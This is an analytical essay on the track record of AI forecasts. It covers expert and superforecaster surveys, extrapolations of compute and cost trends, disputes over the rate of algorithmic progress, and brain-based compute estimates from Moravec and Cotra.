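AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, and more than 1,000 researchers responded. Their median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If the two figures are comparable, researchers became slightly more pessimistic about mathematics over a year in which AI improved at it.

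In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems. The researchers had expected the milestone to take almost thirty years, but it took less than two. The survey counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so by that definition the milestone may have been reached by November 2025.

In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge, who released the proof, describes guiding the approach until the AI pulled far ahead near the end. The survey question has no rule about how much human guidance is allowed, so a strict judge might object that he did some of the work, though it would be odd to deny the milestone on that ground. Todd also counts an AI solution from September 2026 to another Millennium problem, on the equations of fluid flow, but the Riemann proof is the clearer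 case because a computer has checked every step.

A second objection is that a median of 2054 still allows for earlier success. That is true, so the forecast should be judged by how much probability the researchers gave to an early success. Someone who thought the chance was the same every year and would add up to 50 percent after 30 years would put the chance of success in the first two years at 1 − 0.5^(2/30), or about 4.5 percent. On the statement "AI will solve such a problem within two years", that person's Brier score would be a very poor 0.91. The respondents disagreed, so their average curve would give a somewhat different probability, but it would have to be much higher to make this a good forecast.

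By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, so this was not an isolated result. Researchers were wrong about the order of events as well as the dates. The 2023 respondents expected AI to install the electrical wiring in a new house ten years before it solved a famous problem in mathematics. AI solved such a problem first, and Brooks's 2026 review found that robots still could not do much simpler household jobs.

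Todd, who writes about AI and takes part in a forecasting panel, had given a 7 percent chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having original insights. Many researchers probably made the same assumption, which was reasonable before anybody had tested it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress, in a July 2025 forecast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

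### A survey about methods

Researchers have also forecast which methods will work. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in America, published a survey of 475 respondents. Seventy-six percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

A system can prove theorems without being an AGI, so the proofs of 2026 don't refute this majority's view. Like other forecasts about methods, this one is hard to score, because it has no date and it is unclear what counts as "current approaches". The survey is good evidence of what researchers believed in 2025. It would have been more useful as a forecast if it had included a question about what current methods would still be unable to do by a date such as 2030.

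### Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest that, unlike a survey, rewarded accuracy. Forecasters competed for prizes by predicting benchmark scores up to 2025. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best model at the time scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022 and a little over 50 percent by 2025.

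Steinhardt found even the forecast pace surprisingly fast. In June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored 50 percent. The forecast had implied that reaching that score would take almost four years, but it took about ten months.

In the same month, June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute opened a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran until October. Its 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters, who are people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could change each other's minds, and whether skill at short-range questions was associated with particular views about the long run. It rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

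By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. These include MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages.

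| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four questions, but the experts did not do well either. On the question about the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would have scored.

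Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon removal. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. These results count against the idea that experts understand their own field better, and are consistent with specialists simply tending to be optimistic about their own subject.

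Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best group and the worst were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The choice of questions somewhat favored these rules, because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

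### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Later panels asked about AI alone and over shorter periods. For its 2025 survey, the website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media, and asked them to predict the year-end values of various measures. The respondents were young and expected unusually fast progress. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years before the AI Impacts date. Epoch AI published an analysis of the forecasts, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

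| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
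| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts look impressive, though the group was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some participants argued that companies train their models specifically to do well on the test and that scores rise fast once they begin to climb. Epoch AI thinks those arguments were right and isn't sure why the score stopped at 81 percent.

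The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the highest known score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 percent too high among those who answered afterwards, so pooling the two groups cancelled most of the error.

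Participants' biggest error was underestimating revenue. This was only partly because the survey form gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date; the true figure at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

Participants could give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. The range contained the answer 87 percent of the time for SWE-bench Verified, so people were if anything a little too cautious there, but only 58 percent of the time for revenue. OpenAI also raised from "medium" to "high" its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which participants had given only a 30 percent chance. Epoch AI suggests that participants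 did better on benchmarks partly because they had more good data to extrapolate from. Their errors about the wider world went in both directions, since they overestimated public concern by a factor of three.

### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asks the same people new questions over three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Following the same people should show how their views change, which is hard to separate from changes in who responded when each survey has different respondents.

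In October 2026 Todd compared the panel's forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. When he joined in August 2025, he expected faster progress than most of the panel, predicting that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming contests, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average. AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

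Forecasts of time horizons and revenue were also too low. Most participants expected the 80 percent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Even the fast-paced AI 2027 scenario gave too low a figure for the leading company's revenue.

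In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. He reckons that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. This judgement about company leaders needs the most caution because they seldom state probabilities, so it rests on Todd's reading of what they said, whereas the panel members answered fixed questions. The executives' failed forecasts about driverless cars in Brooks's scorecard also suggest that the ranking may not hold for machines that have to work in the physical world.

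The misses are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, since scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro probably rose for the same reasons. Most participants correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

His explanation of his errors is useful because other forecasters could have made the same ones. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early part of the curve. When a low score is growing by a steady multiple, it takes as long to double from 2 to 4 percent as from 10 to 20. Someone who sees the first rise only as a gain of two percentage points will expect the score to go from 10 to 12 in that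 time.

One prominent long-range forecast from LEAP has already resolved. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened in 2026, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.16. The score looks far better than the AI Impacts result, and some of the difference is real. But "substantially help" is easier to satisfy than "solve", and LEAP's experts answered after AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. A forecast of 60 percent by 2040 also gives little indication of how likely they thought success was by 2026.

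Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. Murphy and colleagues add that the great majority of the forecasts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who say superintelligence will arrive soon. In June 2026 the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. The panel gave that date after AI had exceeded many of its short-range forecasts but before AI first solved a Millennium problem. How much these events should change the date depends on what AGI is defined to require beyond high scores and proving theorems.

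The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report on LEAP after outside readers objected to how it described one question. For that question, participants predicted how the panel would eventually judge AI progress, but the report presented their answers as if they were ordinary probabilities about the progress itself.

### From short-range skill to long-range views

If forecasters who were accurate on short-range questions also agreed about the distant future, that would be a reason to trust their view. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for this pattern in the 2022 tournament. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

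This result is only weak evidence against a link between accuracy and estimates of risk. Participants differed little in accuracy and there were only 38 questions, so much of the difference between high and low scorers was probably luck, which could easily hide a real link. The result also doesn't show whether accurate short-range forecasters are more accurate at long range, because nobody knows yet whose beliefs about 2100 are right. For now, it rules out citing the tournament's best forecasters in support of either high or low estimates of risk.

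The AI Digest survey had a similar result. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but were no more accurate. Their average score on the benchmark questions was −0.014, against +0.059 for those who expected it later, and chance could easily explain the difference. Such questions may fail to separate the two camps because, as Epoch AI points out, two people can agree on next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, had a median date for AGI of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over how far benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, so the next set of results may not resolve it.

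A better test would use short-range questions on which the long-range views depend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one candidate, from a pilot study of whether AI research could speed itself up. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20 percent, and superforecasters 8 percent, that progress in the next few years would compress six years of advances, on the scale of those from 2018 to 2024, into two. Estimates rose to 18 percent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. People could find out within a few years whether AI can do that, and the answer should change some minds about the decades that follow.

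Few people collected scorable AI forecasts decades ago, so direct evidence on long-range accuracy has to come from other subjects. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, asked political experts for probabilities covering the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues compared those forecasts with what happened. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy fell faster for border changes, where specialists had no advantage at short range.

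Short-range accuracy therefore gave some indication of long-range accuracy, but for subjects rather than individual forecasters. If experts can't beat well-informed outsiders over five years, their 25-year forecasts on the same subject deserve less trust. The evidence for AI is mixed. Experts in the 2022 tournament beat the superforecasters on AI progress, but perhaps only because they were more bullish. The comparison is also generous to AI forecasts, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that seldom change. In most years no country acquires a nuclear weapon and no border moves, while AI benchmark scores can go from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent within two years.

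The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent.

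## Extrapolating the cost of computing and of AI

A forecaster who distrusts expert opinion can extend a past trend instead. The 2022 tournament produced no evidence that even the median forecast beat a rule that only extended past trends. This method is especially common for forecasting costs. Researchers can check its record outside AI because price data for chemicals, appliances and solar panels go back decades.

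### Moore's law and Wright's law

Most cost extrapolations follow one of two rules. The first is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed fraction each year. Gordon Moore's original prediction, in 1965, was that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. A cost that halves every two years falls by about 29 percent a year, and after ten years it is 1/32 of what it was.

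Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, the cost per unit falls by a fixed fraction each time total output to date doubles. This cost is *a*·*x*^(−*b*), where *x* is total output to date, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), a fall of about 20 percent if *b* is 0.32.

The two rules suggest different policies. If Wright's law describes what causes the fall in costs, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them, but if Moore's law does, costs will fall over time regardless of how many it buys.

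In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They fitted each rule to the data up to some past year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. One rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between rules.

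The small advantage of Wright's law is also less useful than it looks. The law gives the cost at a given level of output, so forecasting the cost in a given year requires forecasting output first.

The rules perform alike because output usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative output doubles every three years and cost falls 20 percent per doubling, cost falls about 7 percent every year, which fits Moore's law. In general, if output grows at a rate *g* and cost falls at a rate *r*, both rules hold with *b* = *r*/*g*. The economist Devendra Sahal had pointed this out decades earlier, and Nagy and colleagues found that the data fit his formula closely. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one rule missed, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between the two rules is therefore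 only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

### How uncertainty grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors in Moore's law forecasts should be. They model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The shocks are permanent, so one that raises cost in a single year raises the whole future path of cost.

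The forecaster doesn't know the true drift and estimates it as the average yearly change over the past *m* years. The forecast for *t* years ahead is today's log cost plus *t* times that estimate. It can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive in each of the *t* years, and since each has variance *K*², together they contribute *K*²*t*. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. As an average over *m* years, it has variance *K*²/*m*, and multiplying it by *t* multiplies that variance by *t*². Adding the two gives:

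error variance = *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

With ten years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the expected squared error is *K*²(10 + 10) = 20*K*². The typical error is the square root of this, about 4.5 times the one-year noise *K*. For solar modules, *K* is about 0.15, so the typical error in log cost is 0.67, or a factor of about two in either direction. For transistors, *K* is 0.24 and the typical error is a factor of about three.

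Future shocks and error in the estimated trend contribute equally to the variance of the forecast error when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. In longer forecasts, the trend error contributes more. A forecast twenty years ahead from ten years of data has a typical error of 7.7*K*, and most of the variance comes from the trend error.

To check the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from five past yearly changes. Errors grew with how far ahead the forecasts looked, much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The formula fit well once they allowed for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years. In the ten-year example, this correction raises the typical error from 4.5*K* to about 5.9*K*.

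The match is good partly because they chose the strength of the correction to fit these same errors. A weaker correction, estimated from the price histories themselves, fitted the errors less well. At horizons beyond about 11 years, progress also tended to be a little slower than forecast, although there were few such forecasts to judge by.

The choice of technologies also makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the record would not have known which ones to drop. Their results therefore measure how well Moore's law predicts the costs of technologies that keep improving, an easier task than predicting which ones will keep improving.

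### The measured trends for AI

The table gives recent estimates for the main AI costs. The first three ranges show statistical or personal uncertainty, while the last shows the spread between tasks.

| Quantity | Change per year | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | up 1.49× | 1.36–1.66× (90%) | Sales, 2023–2025 |
| Cost of training frontier models | up 3.5× | none given | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
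| Compute needed for fixed performance, pretraining only | down 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) | Language models, 2012–2023 |
| Compute needed for fixed performance, all training | down 10× | 2–50× (80%) | Best guess, February 2026 |
| Price of running a model at fixed capability | down 50× (median) | 9–900× across tasks | Prices to early 2025 |

The chip figure comes from Epoch AI, which divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid, in constant dollars. At 49 percent a year, the performance a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, somewhat faster than the 2.07 years Epoch AI estimated for the earlier graphics chips that machine-learning researchers typically used. For AI chips, the improvement was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 percent a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

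These figures use the peak speeds on chipmakers' specification sheets, which leave out memory and communication between chips, both of which matter for running AI agents. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for plain computing power.

Three years of data are too few to forecast the next ten reliably. Among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster were also noisier. Their fitted line implies a *K* of about 0.32 for a technology improving as fast as AI chips. With three years of data (*m* = 3), the typical error in a ten-year forecast is a factor of about eight. The central forecast is that a dollar will buy 54 times as much performance, but one typical error either way gives a range of about 6 to 450 times. With 15 years of data, the typical error would be a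 factor of less than four.

AI chips also offer a rough test of Wright's law. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. Under Wright's law, performance per dollar should have risen unusually fast during this period, but it barely changed. The test is weak because the period was short and Nvidia could have kept any savings as profit.

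The same dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth in training cost at 3.5-fold a year and the growth in training compute at fivefold. The two are consistent, since five divided by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar is about 3.4. But the cost of the most expensive single run has grown more slowly in recent years. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run by then cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. That is about a doubling each year, whereas growth of 3.5-fold a year would have produced about a 65-fold increase. GPT-4 may have been unusually expensive for its time, and developers may have put more of their money into other work since then.

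The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a new model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating training data.

Training costs cannot keep rising 3.5-fold a year for a decade. They would grow 276,000-fold, and a run that costs $300 million today would cost about $80 trillion, most of the world's annual economic output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that continued fivefold annual growth in training compute would allow runs about 3,000 times larger by 2030. Anyone who extends this trend to 2036 has to explain who would pay, or how chips could become cheap enough to make up the difference.

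### Why the price of a capability falls at such different speeds

Epoch AI measured how fast the price of a given AI capability fell. It chose a benchmark score, such as GPT-4's on PhD-level science questions, found the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and fitted a constant yearly rate of decline to those prices. The price of matching GPT-4's science score fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and many scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

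Part of the difference is timing. The price of matching GPT-3 on general knowledge fell from $60 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about tenfold a year. The price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions fell from $6 to $0.18 in less than eight months, and the fitted line gives a rate of 400-fold a year. The fastest declines all began after January 2024. The median rate was 50-fold a year across all the data and 200-fold in the data from after that date, and nobody knew whether the faster rate would last.

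How fast the cost falls also depends on the difficulty of the task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.23-fold on the harder AIME 2024, an American olympiad qualifying exam. Once a small model can do an easy task, the price quickly drops to that of running a small model. Harder problems have tended to need large models or long reasoning. Reasoning models also produce many more tokens per answer, so the price per solved problem can be high even when the price per token is low. Epoch AI left them out of its comparison for this reason.

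Prices also include profit, so they can fall because margins shrink. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that this explained the declines. *The Price of Progress* tried to remove the effect of competition by looking only at models that anyone can download and run. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it estimated the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year.

Prices fall much more slowly when measured by market tier. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that they halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. The economy models of 2026 are much better than those of 2023, so the price of the tier falls more slowly than the price of a fixed level of capability.

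None of the fixed-capability rates makes sense as a ten-year forecast. A price that fell 50-fold a year for ten years would end at about a hundred-quadrillionth of its starting level. The rates describe the first few years after a capability appears, before buyers move on to something better.

### Why spending rises while prices fall

Total spending rises when the quantity people buy grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Epoch AI's figures show this for AI chips. Buyers spent about $3.8 billion on them in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so in the later quarter they bought about 40 times as much computing power for about 16 times as much money.

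A forecast that AI will get cheaper can be right about a fixed capability but wrong about what a company spends on AI. Customers prefer the newest model to a discounted one from last year, and *The Price of Progress* found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more costly models. Developers also spend what they save from cheaper computing on larger experiments. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI put the growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

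### The dispute over algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the hardest of these trends to measure, and long-range forecasts depend heavily on it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits, now looks too late, partly because it underestimated algorithmic progress.

For a while the estimates seemed to agree. In 2024 Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a similar figure for image recognition, nine months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three separate estimates for language models, all between six and eight months.

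Other methods give much faster rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found gains of about four- to fivefold a year, with wide uncertainty intervals. A February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure was between twofold and 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimated about 60-fold.

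Small samples cause some of the disagreement. One method is to pick a capability level and plot the least compute that any model has needed to reach it over time, but published compute figures exist for few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and roughly matched it with about a fifth of the compute. If that pace held for a year, it would be a 244-million-fold improvement. Another method is to fit a statistical model to all the data, usually by assuming that every company has equally good methods at any given time. One critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

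Copying a capability is easier than reaching it first. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Developers can't distill a capability that no model has yet. MIRI's 60-fold figure is for catching up, so it suits a forecast of when smaller companies will match today's best systems. Using it to forecast when a new capability will appear would probably give a date that is much too early.

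The most serious challenge is that much of the measured gain may depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from an older type of network called an LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold. Even with published estimates for the improvements they had not tested, the total stayed below 100-fold.

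They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this widening gap to the compute budgets of 2023 and attributed a 352-fold gain to the switch to transformers, a 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else. These multiply to about 3,360-fold. The first two, which depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total gain, measured logarithmically.

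If this is right, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same design, which runs only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63 percent a year, simply because the models are getting larger. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth by that comparison is zero.

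The evidence for this is thin at large scales. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to budgets up to about a million times larger. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might have done better with more careful tuning, and they did not test better training data. Patel and Han did, and concluded that pretraining progress comes mostly from data. Epoch AI also notes that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

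For long-range forecasts, the dispute matters most if spending slows. Forecasters usually multiply the growth in training compute by the rate of algorithmic progress, which treats the two as independent. If algorithmic gains depend on scale, a limit on training budgets would slow both, and a forecast that lowered only the growth in compute would still be too optimistic.

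## Dating human-level AI from the computing power it would need

Forecasters have also used trends in computing to predict when human-level AI will arrive. They estimate how much computing power it would need, project how much developers will be able to afford each year, and find the year when developers could first afford enough. They usually base the estimate of what it would need on the brain, the only known example of general intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec was using this method by 1974.

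### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood what it does and had written robot vision programs that do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimates that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes:

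100 instructions × 1,000,000 points × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

Moravec's third estimate of the brain's computing power was 10¹⁴ operations a second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his first, in 1974, was 10¹², and that he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble that much computing power in ten years. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. For the third estimate he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The requirement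 rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998, but his forecast date for a cheap machine stayed at around 2030 because the cost of computing had started to fall faster.

Moravec checked his figure for the brain against Deep Blue, which played chess at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of that figure. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the comparison adds little support for his figure.

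The predicted computing power arrived on time. *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and by 2004 Virginia Tech had built a machine that fast from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. By 2025 a graphics card costing about $2,000 could do roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Human-level AI did not arrive with the supercomputers, so Yudkowsky (2021) treats Moravec's work as a failed forecast of AGI for about 2010 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. That reading is disputable, because Moravec's 2010 date was for hardware, and in 1998 he said only that humanlike robots would be possible before the middle of the 21st century.

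Moravec's broader claim, that AI improves as researchers get faster computers, has held up well. He noticed that AI programs ran at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, and that they improved quickly once the machines got faster. He expected big computers to learn from large training sets and pass the results on to cheaper machines, which is roughly how companies train and run language models today. He also expected machines to prove theorems well before they matched people's hand-eye coordination, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 got that order wrong.

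His figure for the brain leaves out the cost of training, though. It covers only the speed at which a finished mind would run.

### Biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra announced a much more elaborate version of the method, which estimates the compute needed to train a system. Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, which probably had most of the money in AI safety, according to Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

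Nobody knows how much compute human-level AI would need, so Cotra made six guesses, each tied to a biological quantity and assuming the algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI summarises these "anchors" and the weight she gave each one.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 35%, shared with long horizon |
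| Genome | A network with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 35%, shared with short horizon |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

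For the lifetime anchor, Cotra's first figure was about 10²⁷ FLOP. She thought this was too low, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The figure also implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of the one for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, would already have been enough. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

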